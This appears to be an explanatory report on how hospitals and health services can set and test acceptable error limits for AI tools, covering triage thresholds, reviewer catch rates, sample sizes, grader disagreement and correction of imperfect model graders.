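If clinicians check drafts less carefully after an update, the residual error rate rises only if the drop in scrutiny outweighs the improvement in the drafts. When 2.5% of drafts are faulty and clinicians catch 60% of the faults, the residual rate is 1%. If an update halves the draft error rate to 1.25%, the residual rate rises only if clinicians catch less than 20%. If the update reduces the draft error rate only to 2%, the residual rate rises once the catch rate drops below 50%. A small improvement that makes clinicians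 much more confident is therefore riskier than a large one. Once the draft error rate is below the old residual rate, the residual rate can't rise even if nobody checks, provided that the errors are equally serious.

In Tajima's simulation, there was no range in which a more accurate AI led to more errors. In the model, each 10-point gain in accuracy raised reliance by only about two points. In one of the underlying experiments, people agreed with the AI in 64.2% of cases when it was right half the time and in 66.4% when it was right 80% of the time. Reliance seems to respond weakly to accuracy. This limits the paradox of better AI causing more errors, but it also means that people follow poor systems almost as readily as good ones.

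This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments did not follow clinicians through months of signing good drafts. The paradox is also more likely when an update fixes mainly the easy errors. The update in the earlier example removed 100 visible mistakes and left 50 visible mistakes and 100 omissions. If clinicians relax, they might catch 60% of the visible mistakes instead of 80%, and 10% of the omissions instead of 30%. Then 110 faulty summaries would go out each month, 20 with visible mistakes and 90 with omissions, compared with 100 before the update. Patients would be slightly worse off even though the tool's draft error rate fell by 40%.

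### What the clinician adds

A clinician who knows the patient can find errors that checking the output against the record would miss, such as an out-of-date medicine list. Clinicians can also notice kinds of error that nobody thought to test for.

Review also makes someone accountable. Patients can ask the doctor who signed a summary to explain it, much as judges can ask lawyers to explain AI-written documents they file. But holding clinicians responsible for errors doesn't make them better at finding mistakes. NHS England advises that the organisation may remain liable for harm, so a hospital that relies on signatures still has a financial reason to know how often errors get past review.

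How much time a drafting tool saves depends partly on how quickly staff review its drafts. If staff take 15 minutes to write a summary, 10,000 summaries a month take 2,500 hours. Checking each draft against the record for five minutes would take about 833 hours, and glancing at each for one minute would take about 167. A hospital that counts on the larger saving when it buys the tool is also accepting that reviewers will catch fewer errors, even if it has not measured how many they catch.

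### Limits on the clinician and the tool together

The hospital could apply its 1% limit to signed summaries instead of drafts. A second clinician, with time to read the full record, would check a sample of them. The resulting error rate would include the tool's errors that clinicians missed and any errors that clinicians added, which are the ones that can affect patients. The audits NHS England recommends could supply this figure if auditors check finished documents against the record.

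A limit on signed summaries alone has a weakness. If 10% of drafts were faulty and clinicians caught 90%, the hospital would meet its limit, but a few busy weeks could quickly push it over. If the catch rate slipped to 80%, the number of faulty summaries would double from 100 to 200 a month. The hospital therefore also needs a limit on drafts, which it can work out by rearranging the formula:

highest acceptable draft error rate = limit on signed summaries ÷ (1 − catch rate)

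This calculation should use a catch rate that clinicians can sustain on a bad night. If they catch 30% of faulty drafts, no more than about 1.4% of drafts may be faulty, so the tool with a 2.5% rate would fail. It would just pass if they caught 60%. A hospital that has never measured its catch rate should assume a low one, since an optimistic guess could lead it to approve a tool whose faulty drafts its clinicians don't catch often enough.

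Having two limits also lets the maker and the hospital each answer for what they control. The maker can control how many drafts are faulty but not how carefully a hospital's staff read them, so the limit on drafts belongs in the contract with the maker. The hospital should answer for the limit on signed summaries because it decides how much time clinicians get to check the drafts.

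## Working out the number

The hospital's 1% limit on signed summaries is the rate at which its staff made major errors before the tool arrived. The hospital could instead have set the limit by comparing the consequences of different errors, using the levels of risk that safety regulators tolerate, or asking people what they would accept. These methods can produce very different limits for the same tool.

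### Comparing the costs of errors

Suppose a health service runs a chat tool that tells people whether to go to an emergency department. Sending someone who doesn't need to go has a cost, C, mostly in waiting time and staff time. Sending someone who does need to go has a benefit, B, which is the harm it prevents. If the chance of an emergency is p, the expected benefit of sending the person is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Sending them is the better choice when the benefit is larger, which happens when

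p > C ÷ (B + C)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975 to help doctors decide whether to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis. If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1 ÷ (19 + 1), or 5%, and the tool should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is higher than that. If missing an emergency is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%.

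A tool with a 5% referral threshold can still miss more than 5% of emergencies. Suppose 1,000 people use the tool, 100 of them have an emergency, and 600 of the 1,000 each have only a 3% chance of one. The tool follows the threshold and tells those 600 to stay at home, so it misses 18 of the 100 emergencies, or 18%. To miss fewer, it would need better information about each person, or it would have to refer people below the threshold, which means treating a missed emergency as more than 19 times as bad as a needless referral.

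Net benefit compares whole systems using the same cost ratio. It equals the number of emergencies a system refers minus the number of needless referrals multiplied by C ÷ B, all divided by the number of users. Suppose Tool A refers 95 of the 100 emergencies and 270 of the 900 other people. At a ratio of 19 to 1, the 270 needless referrals reduce the 95 by about 14, so the tool scores 81 per 1,000 users. Tool B refers 85 emergencies and only 90 other people, and scores 80. Referring everyone scores 53. At 9 to 1, Tool A scores 65, Tool B scores 75 and referring everyone scores zero.

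The choice between the tools therefore depends on the ratio, and no experiment can establish what it should be. A missed emergency harms the patient, while a needless referral also delays everyone else in the waiting room. The method also works in reverse. A service that has already chosen a threshold of 10% can see that it is treating one missed emergency as equal to nine needless referrals, and can consider whether it intended that.

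### Trauma norms and ChatGPT Health

Under-triage means treating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means the reverse. American trauma surgeons have long had norms for both. The American College of Surgeons has treated about 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage as acceptable when deciding which injured patients need a major trauma centre or a full trauma team. The over-triage figure is higher because surgeons judge missing a severe injury to be much worse than overestimating a minor one, but both figures also reflect what trauma services can achieve.

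Even these norms are ambiguous, because researchers calculate under-triage in two ways. Some divide the missed patients by all severely injured patients, and others by all patients who did not get the full response. The chat tool that missed 18 emergencies would have an under-triage rate of 18% by the first method (18 of 100 emergencies) and 3% by the second (18 of the 600 people it told to stay at home).

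Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found much higher rates in a consumer product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to advise the public on health, including how urgently to see a clinician. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had given an opinion, such as that the problem wasn't serious. Three physicians decided the correct advice on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

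Of 64 responses to emergencies, 33 (51.6%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. This under-triage rate is about ten times the trauma norm, but it comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. Of 128 responses to non-urgent cases, 83 (64.8%) were too cautious.

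In a separate test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 responses. Pooling the two tests gives 33 misses in 192, or 17%. The rate among real users depends on how many of their emergencies look like the asthma case and how many look like a stroke, so neither 52% nor 17% measures it. The over-triage rate is also less alarming than it looks, because the responses mostly advised a scheduled doctor's appointment and never the emergency department. Each of those errors wastes much less than calling out a trauma team unnecessarily.

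The measured rate also depends on how the tool has to answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work. In the original format, which required the models to choose one of four letters, they under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as patients' messages and let the models reply in prose, the rate rose to 50%. When the models received the same messages but had to choose a letter, the rate was 21%.

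In every prose "miss", the chatbot advised the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day, and the graders scored this as the 24-to-48-hour level. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient could check, such as a glucose reading. A grader has to reduce that advice to one letter, although in real use the patient would reply. The physician who checked the grading also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department. Because each format produced new answers, the study can't separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring. A regulator has to specify how a chatbot may answer, and how graders should treat advice such as "go if your ketones are high", before it can apply a 5% limit.

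Other studies give lower rates. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. The study with the lowest rate counted only potentially harmful cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage rates of 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1 in high-risk respiratory cases. The ChatGPT-5.5 rate comes from four under-triaged responses out of 50, and 50 responses are too few to tell whether the model meets a 5% norm.

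Some models also err in the other direction. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors were over-triage. With an ordinary prompt, the models recognised both emergencies every time but correctly identified only 13.4% of cases that needed no professional care. At 19 to 1, that could be a reasonable trade-off, but a health service would soon notice the extra patients.

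### The people now doing the task

Requiring a system to be no worse than the people now doing the job avoids having to put a value on harm. A hospital using this standard still has to decide which people to compare with, choose between their average and, as the FDA has suggested, their median, and measure their errors on the same task. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe a Copenhagen radiology department that introduced an AI tool for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. Earlier studies had put human error at 3% to 6% for general X-ray examinations, but at 10% to 14% for this diagnosis when judged against experts. The tool's error rate was 13%, roughly two to four times the general human rate but within the human range for this diagnosis.

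Some of that 10% to 14% is probably disagreement rather than error, because experts can reach different conclusions about the same knee. Including disagreement makes the baseline generous, since a tool could then be plainly wrong as often as specialists differ over borderline cases.

How carefully someone checks matters as much. Suppose the hospital's 1% came from auditors who found only half of the major errors in staff summaries, so the true rate was 2%. The hospital then checks the new tool's signed summaries more closely and finds 90% of the major errors. If the true rate with the tool is 1.5%, the hospital measures 1.35% and rejects a safer arrangement than the one it has. The same graders should check both sets of summaries.

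An employer can also judge a system by what it expects of its staff. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has done this with its own work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored each output by hand against the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. In October 2026, the two best models scored 65% on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

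A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The hospital would also need to decide whether to compare its AI system with a senior doctor, a trainee or a temporary doctor on a night shift.

Epoch's score does not measure how often its own employees meet the standard, and their first drafts presumably need revision too. A 100% rule is suitable for deciding whether to stop checking a task altogether, but it would be too strict for a tool whose output someone will check, such as the hospital's. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the October test, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try and Epoch had begun to automate that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, models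 will keep failing the remaining tasks even as they take over more of the work.

For some uses, nobody does the task now. Suppose 100 people in a district have an emergency at night, when no nurse or doctor is available to advise them. Without a chatbot, 60 go to hospital and 40 wait until morning. A chatbot advises 80 of them correctly and wrongly tells 20 to wait, and everyone follows its advice. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the two groups, 32 of the 40 who would have waited now go, and 12 of the 60 who would have gone now wait. The number going to hospital rises from 60 to 80, so the district is better off with the chatbot, even though it misses one emergency in five, four times the trauma norm.

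But the 12 people would have been safer without the chatbot. Comparing totals hides the harm to them, but a court that hears one of their cases will consider it. The district could reduce the problem by having the chatbot advise people to seek care but never to wait. The district should also tighten the chatbot's error limit if it later opens a night phone line that misses one emergency in ten.

### Levels of risk that regulators tolerate

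Some industries start from the harm and work back to a permitted rate of failure. Aircraft makers must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which US and European regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from the accident record at the time. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it and divided that rate among them.

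The method works for parts such as pumps and valves, which wear out at rates engineers can measure. Aviation standards do not assign a failure probability to software, because its faults come from design mistakes. Instead, they require stricter development and checking for software whose faults would have worse consequences. Unlike with ordinary aircraft software, testers can estimate a generative model's error rate by sampling, but they can't read enough discharge summaries to confirm a rate close to one in a billion.

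Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses levels of risk that are easier to apply to a hospital. Its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests that a yearly risk of death is normally intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, employers must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

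To use these levels, the hospital needs to know how often a major error kills someone. Suppose one in 500 faulty summaries does. At a 1% error rate, a patient's risk is 1 in 50,000 per discharge, which falls between the HSE's two levels for the public. The 1 in 10,000 ceiling would allow errors in 5% of signed summaries, and the 1 in a million level in only 0.05%. The hospital would have to choose a point in this hundredfold range by asking what each improvement costs, so using fixed levels of risk would not avoid the need to weigh costs.

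The range also depends on the guess about how often a faulty summary is fatal. If one in 100 were fatal, the ceiling would be 1%, the rate at which staff already make major errors. Patients who are often in hospital face more risk, so for someone discharged six times a year the original ceiling of 5% falls to about 0.8%, which is below the hospital's present rate of major errors. Even a risk of death of 1 in 50,000 per discharge would lead to two or three deaths a year across the hospital's 120,000 summaries.

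### What people say they accept

The Copenhagen department became interested in error limits when its new tool misclassified the first patient, and the team was surprised at how sceptical this made them. At a morning meeting in February 2022, the team asked staff what error rate they would accept from radiographers and radiologists reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI. Among 44 people, the average answers were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

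A 6.8% limit would have ruled out the tool, which was wrong 13% of the time. The 11.3% limit for humans could also have ruled out some of the staff's own colleagues, since human readers were wrong 10% to 14% of the time. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would shrink the gap between the averages from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. The averages also hide wide disagreement, and some of the votes came from secretaries and administrative staff, who do not read X-rays.

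For *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. They asked about algorithms that predict whether borrowers will default, offenders will reoffend and job applicants will be suitable, and about algorithms that assess health behaviour. Respondents estimated that the algorithms were wrong about one time in four, but would accept only error rates 14 to 21 percentage points below their estimates. Most overestimated the accuracy of a widely used algorithm for predicting reoffending.

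Unlike the Danish staff, the German respondents did not consistently hold algorithms to a stricter standard than human experts. The Danish survey asked the same people both questions in a row, which invites comparison, while the German survey randomly assigned each person to questions about either algorithms or experts. So part of the demand for a stricter limit on AI may come from asking about the two side by side.

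The German survey also shows how hard it is to turn an acceptable error rate into a policy. Rebitschek and colleagues applied the average answers on credit scoring to 1,000 people, of whom 21 would default. The algorithm could miss one of the 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the 979 who would repay. About three-quarters of the people it flagged would then be good borrowers. Few respondents probably meant to accept that, but it follows from a modest-sounding false alarm rate of about 6%. Answers also varied with personal circumstances. People who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to accept an algorithm that wrongly rated applicants as suitable, presumably because they could benefit from the mistake.

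*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with sixteen Swedish women attending a hospital that was already trying out AI for reading breast scans. The women accepted radiologists' mistakes much more readily than the AI's, because they saw making mistakes as human, and most expected technology in healthcare to make no errors. No tool could meet that standard, yet many of the women would have accepted AI if it found more cancers than radiologists did. The same person can therefore give opposite answers when asked about mistakes and when asked about cancers found.

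The women were more consistent about which kind of error they preferred. They would rather have extra appointments and worry than a missed cancer, which supports a high cost ratio in the threshold formula. But only 16 of the 63 women invited took part, and the group had high trust in healthcare. None had had breast cancer, and 13 had never been called back after a scan, so most had not experienced the false alarm they said they would prefer.

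### Whether AI should meet a stricter limit

Two of the Swedish women said strictness was justified because an AI system can repeat the same error across many patients, which is a better reason than the belief that machines should be perfect. Repeated errors also undermine safeguards. If two independent readers each miss 5% of cancers, together they will miss about 0.25%. If both readers are copies of the same AI system, they may miss the same cancers, and the combined rate could stay close to 5%. A hospital that uses the same model to write summaries and check them could have this problem without knowing it.

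The number of people affected is a weaker reason for a stricter limit. If 200 hospitals use the drafting tool and 1% of their signed summaries are faulty, 20,000 faulty summaries go out each month, but staff at those hospitals would have produced the same number without the tool. Scale does justify a stricter limit when a tool does work that nobody did before, or when a fault could reach every hospital at once before anyone notices.

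Accountability is also a concern, but a lower error limit does little to address it. Some of the women held the radiologist responsible for the AI's mistakes, since a tool can't take responsibility. Halving the permitted error rate halves the number of people harmed, but each of them still needs someone to explain what happened and compensate them. The hospital has to arrange that whatever the limit is.

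The main argument against a stricter standard is that it can keep a worse service in place. Suppose the hospital cuts its 1% limit for signed summaries to 0.6%, in proportion to the Danish staff's cut from 11.3 to 6.8. A tool with major errors in 2% of its drafts, checked by clinicians who catch 60% of them, would leave errors in 0.8% of signed summaries. The hospital would reject it and go back to staff who make errors in 1%, so 20 more patients a month would go home with a faulty summary. Lenskjold and colleagues similarly argue that AI need not have a lower error rate than people if it keeps to reasonable standards and supports understaffed departments, because it can free radiologists for harder cases.

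The better reason to hold an AI tool to a stricter standard than staff is uncertainty. A hospital has years of experience with its staff's mistakes and perhaps a few weeks with the tool's. It can reasonably require a lower measured error rate from the tool at first, to allow for errors that the test did not include, as long as it relaxes the requirement when the evidence improves. If the measured rates are reliable and the errors are equally harmful, keeping the stricter standard protects nobody.

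### The hospital's limit for drafts

Of these methods, current practice is the hospital's most usable starting point, because the hospital can measure its staff's error rate with the same graders who will check the tool. If at most 1% of signed summaries may contain a major error, and 60% of major errors are caught before signing, then at most 2.5% of drafts may contain one.

That limit holds only while the volume and the kinds of error stay roughly the same. Suppose the tool makes summaries so easy to produce that the hospital starts writing them for short visits, and volume rises from 10,000 a month to 15,000. To keep faulty summaries to no more than 100 a month, the hospital would have to lower the limit on signed summaries to 0.67% and the limit on drafts to about 1.7%. If the same clinicians check the extra drafts and their catch rate drops to 40%, the draft limit falls to about 1.1%.

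A cap on the total is not obviously the right choice, because a patient may be better off with a summary that has a 1% chance of a major error than with no summary. The hospital would have a stronger case for a cap if the new summaries added errors but did little good.

Severity changes the limit more. Suppose 20 of the 100 faulty summaries that staff used to send each month contained a severe error, one that could kill or disable someone, and 80 contained a lesser major error. If the hospital counts a severe error as five lesser ones, its old total is 20 × 5 + 80, or 180 points. Now suppose 40% of the tool's errors are severe. Each faulty summary then scores 2.6 points on average, so the hospital can allow at most 69 a month without exceeding 180 points. That is 0.69% of signed summaries, or about 1.7% of drafts. The table repeats the calculation for other weights and for a tool whose errors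 are less often severe, with clinicians catching 60% of both kinds.

| Weight of a severe error | Draft limit if 40% of the tool's errors are severe | Draft limit if 10% are severe |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a lesser error | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 times as bad | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 20 times as bad | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Only severe errors count | 1.25% | 5% |

Doctors and patients might never agree on whether a severe error is five or 20 times as bad as a lesser one, but for the first tool, the higher weight lowers the limit only from 1.7% to 1.4%. The mix of errors matters more, since at a weight of 20 the limit is about three times as high for the tool that rarely makes severe errors. The hospital can measure the mix by grading a sample of faulty drafts. It needs to do the same for its staff's old summaries, because the 180 points depend on how many of the errors in those summaries were severe.

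## Testing whether a system meets its limit

To find out whether a tool meets the hospital's 2.5% limit for drafts, someone has to check a sample of drafts. The result depends on how many they check, how they choose them and who grades them.

### The plan

The hospital should write its plan before it sees any results, because every choice it makes afterwards could tilt the verdict. A plan for the drafting tool might run like this:

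1. State the limit and the errors it covers, here a major error, whether invented or omitted, in no more than 2.5% of drafts.
2. Fix the size of the sample and draw it at random from recent discharges of every kind.
3. Name graders who have no stake in the result, and say who settles their disagreements.
4. Write the pass rule, for example that the upper confidence bound must be below 2.5%.
5. Freeze the product as staff will use it, including the model version, the prompt and the link to patient records, then run the test.
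6. Report every result, including blank drafts and earlier failed attempts.

The hospital has to test the configured product because a model's error rate depends heavily on the instructions around it. A vendor's figure for the underlying model is therefore a poor guide to the product's error rate. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* compared several ways of prompting for inpatient rehabilitation reports. Hallucinations appeared in 7 of 488 phrases (1.4%) when the prompt dealt with the report section by section, in 16 of 252 (6.3%) with a single prompt for the whole report, and in 84 of 450 (nearly 19%) with the other approaches.

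The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published drafts that cover parts of such a plan. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) gives guidance on choosing and running a benchmark and reporting the results. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what the hospital needs, because it offers a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. These documents can help a hospital measure carefully, but it still has to write its own pass rule.

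### How many outputs to check

Suppose the hospital checks n drafts and finds no major errors. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For example, a tool that makes major errors in 2.5% of drafts has about a 4.9% chance (0.975¹¹⁹) of making none in 119 drafts.

Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three. If a sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The table shows the smallest error-free sample that supports each limit, and the time clinicians would need to check it at ten minutes a draft.

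| Limit | Outputs to check, with no errors found | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

SmartGuideline, the tool that answers from national guidelines, produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests. Its true rate could still be as high as 0.9%, which meets a 1% limit but is nine times a 0.1% limit. The tool also wrongly declined to answer 35 times, so it gave at most 298 answers. The upper bound per answer is slightly above 1%, so the tool would narrowly miss a 1% limit. The best note-writing design that Asgari and colleagues tested for omissions made no major ones in 25 notes, but its true rate could be as high as 11%.

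These error-free samples are the smallest that can show a tool meets its limit, but a tool that does meet it will often make at least one error in a sample that small. Suppose the tool's true error rate is 1.5%, well below the limit of 2.5%. The chance that 119 drafts contain no errors is 0.985¹¹⁹, or about 17%, so the hospital would reject this tool about five times out of six.

A larger sample that allows some errors is fairer. To give a tool with a 1.5% error rate an 80% chance of passing, the hospital has to check about 1,300 drafts and pass the tool if about 23 or fewer are faulty. That takes more than 200 hours of clinicians' time. A tool with a true rate of 0.5% would need only about 250 drafts, with up to two faults allowed. The sample needed depends on how far the tool's error rate is below the limit as well as on the limit itself, so a developer who expects to pass narrowly should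 expect to pay for a large test.

### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' care and drafts notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same rate, according to Healthcare Dive. In September 2024, the company settled with the Texas attorney general, who had called the figures "likely inaccurate".

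Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe hallucinations. Nearly 30 physicians would need a year to read them all at ten minutes each. Pieces had enough summaries to check. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million, about 54 of which would have contained a severe hallucination at the advertised rate.

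A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picked summaries at random, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed the flagged ones. In the process as described, no physician read the summaries that the second AI had passed. If that AI missed half of the severe hallucinations, the true rate was twice the measured one, and the process would not have revealed the difference. The advertised rates also covered only hallucinations, so a summary that left out a blood thinner would not have counted as an error.

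Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and said that the industry had no standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. The last point is fair, and a good reason to define "severe" next to the number. The attorney general's office did not answer when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated, so outsiders can't tell whether the claim was false or only unsupported.

The settlement carried no fine. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's note *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, it bars Pieces from making unsubstantiated claims about accuracy and, for five years, requires the company either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces can ask Texas to end the agreement after one year. A hospital can make the same demands of any vendor without a lawsuit by asking what counts as an error, how many outputs the vendor checked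 and who read the ones its software passed.

### When graders disagree

Clinicians often disagree about whether a draft is faulty, which the arithmetic so far does not account for. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 Belgian clinicians each graded the same 30 summaries of altered versions of real discharge letters. For each summary, they answered 33 questions about whether particular items were correct and complete. On the typical question, 84% gave the same answer.

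Because most items were correct, graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two graders each approve 90% of items. They would agree on 82% by chance, so if they actually agree on 88%, they exceed chance by 6 percentage points out of a possible 18, and kappa is 0.33. The median kappa between pairs of the Belgian clinicians, over questions about layout as well as content, was 0.36. Kappa for the two reviewers in the study of prompts for rehabilitation reports was 0.354.

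Agreement was weakest on medication, which also had the most hallucinations. This is another reason to check the medicine list with ordinary code and use the graders only for the narrative.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement in a much larger collection, a set of AI answers to health questions that physicians had graded against written criteria. In 29,511 cases, each with one answer, one criterion and usually two physicians, the physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered this rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh or lenient graders were not the cause. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones.

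Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds that graders disagreed, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. The hospital can address this by giving graders the full record and specific questions, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it will remain.

When graders disagree, the rule for settling their disagreements can determine whether a system passes. Suppose two clinicians each grade the 1,300 drafts. Both report a major error in 13, and only one reports a major error in another 26. If a draft fails only when both report a major error, the error rate is 1% and the tool passes. If one report is enough, the rate is 3% and the tool fails. A senior clinician could instead settle the 26 disputed drafts, and the tool would then pass if they upheld no more than about ten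 of the reports. The hospital should choose a rule before grading starts, when nobody knows which one the vendor would prefer. It should also publish the number of disputed drafts, because passing only on one senior clinician's decisions is weaker evidence that the tool meets its limit than passing under every rule.

### Correcting an imperfect model grader

A model grader, which is a language model that judges another system's outputs, could read all 10,000 of a month's drafts. Like a diagnostic test, it has a sensitivity, here the share of faulty drafts it flags, and a specificity, the share of sound drafts it passes. If the hospital knows both, it can work back from the share of drafts the grader flags to the true error rate:

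true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose the grader flags 3% of drafts, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The true error rate is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.1%. Of 10,000 drafts in a month, about 114 are faulty, and the grader flags about 102 of those. It also flags 2% of the 9,886 sound drafts, or about 198. About two-thirds of the flags are therefore false alarms. Without the correction, the hospital would reject a tool that easily meets its limit.

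*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models. It counts correct answers instead of errors, so sensitivity there means the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. In its example, a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones makes systems look better than they are when their true accuracy is below 75%, and worse when it is above. A system that is right 99% of the time would appear to be right only about 89% of the time. Such a grader therefore underrates the most accurate systems the most, and those are the systems a strict limit is meant to let through.

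The correction depends on how accurately the hospital knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity. To estimate them, clinicians grade a calibration set, a batch of drafts that the model also grades. Suppose it contains 500 sound drafts and the grader passes 490, or 98%. The true specificity could be between about 96.4% and 99%. With 3% of drafts flagged, the corrected error rate then ranges from zero to about 2.3%, before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 sound drafts graded by hand. When errors are rare, a model grader may therefore save much less human work than it seems to. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and the calibration set, and the hospital should apply its pass rule to that interval.

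*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the same correction, and Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows when it becomes unreliable. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a grader no better than guessing. When this denominator is close to zero, small calibration errors cause large errors in the result.

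A grader can also perform differently on two systems. On biology questions from a standard test, one grader scored 0.38 on this measure when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. In Fiedler's case study, reusing one calibration for two models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong one. If the hospital compares two drafting tools, or the vendor replaces the model, clinicians have to calibrate the grader again.

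Fiedler found that another method was more stable. Clinicians grade a random sample, and the hospital then adjusts the error rate they find by comparing how often the model flags drafts in that sample with how often it flags drafts overall. If clinicians find errors in 1.2% of 1,000 drafts, and the model flags 3.2% of those drafts but 3.0% of the whole month's, the sample was probably a little worse than average. The hospital would lower its estimate slightly, perhaps to 1.1%. The estimate still rests mainly on the clinicians' grades, so a model that grades poorly can do little harm.

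The hospital could also use the grader only to sort drafts and have clinicians judge them. The clinicians would read all 300 flagged drafts and a random 300 of the other 9,700. If they confirm 102 errors among the flagged drafts and find none in the random sample, at most about 1% of the unflagged drafts, or 97, are faulty. The total is then below 200, or 2% of all drafts, and the tool passes. This is the process that Pieces described, with the missing step added. Sorting also gives the hospital far more errors to learn from, since reading 600 drafts at random would have found only about seven.

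Innolitics has proposed having engineers and radiologists audit a model grader against acceptance rates above 95%. That is not enough for a hospital whose tool gets 1% of drafts wrong, because a grader that never flags anything would agree with the auditors on 99% of drafts.

The FDA wants graders to be independent of the maker and the model's developer, and this extends to model graders. But a grader from a different company may still share the drafting tool's blind spots and pass its mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models from different companies often failed on the same question. In one family of four near-identical questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, while the other three caused few failures.

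### Repeated runs and rewording

The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged only 86% when all sixteen answers to a family of questions had to be right. The one-try rate is the right one to compare with a hospital's limit on wrong drafts, because each patient gets one draft. The 86% doesn't mean that 14% of the drafts would be wrong. That consistency score is relevant when a single mistake spoils a long job, or when staff expect a tool that handled a case well once to do so again.

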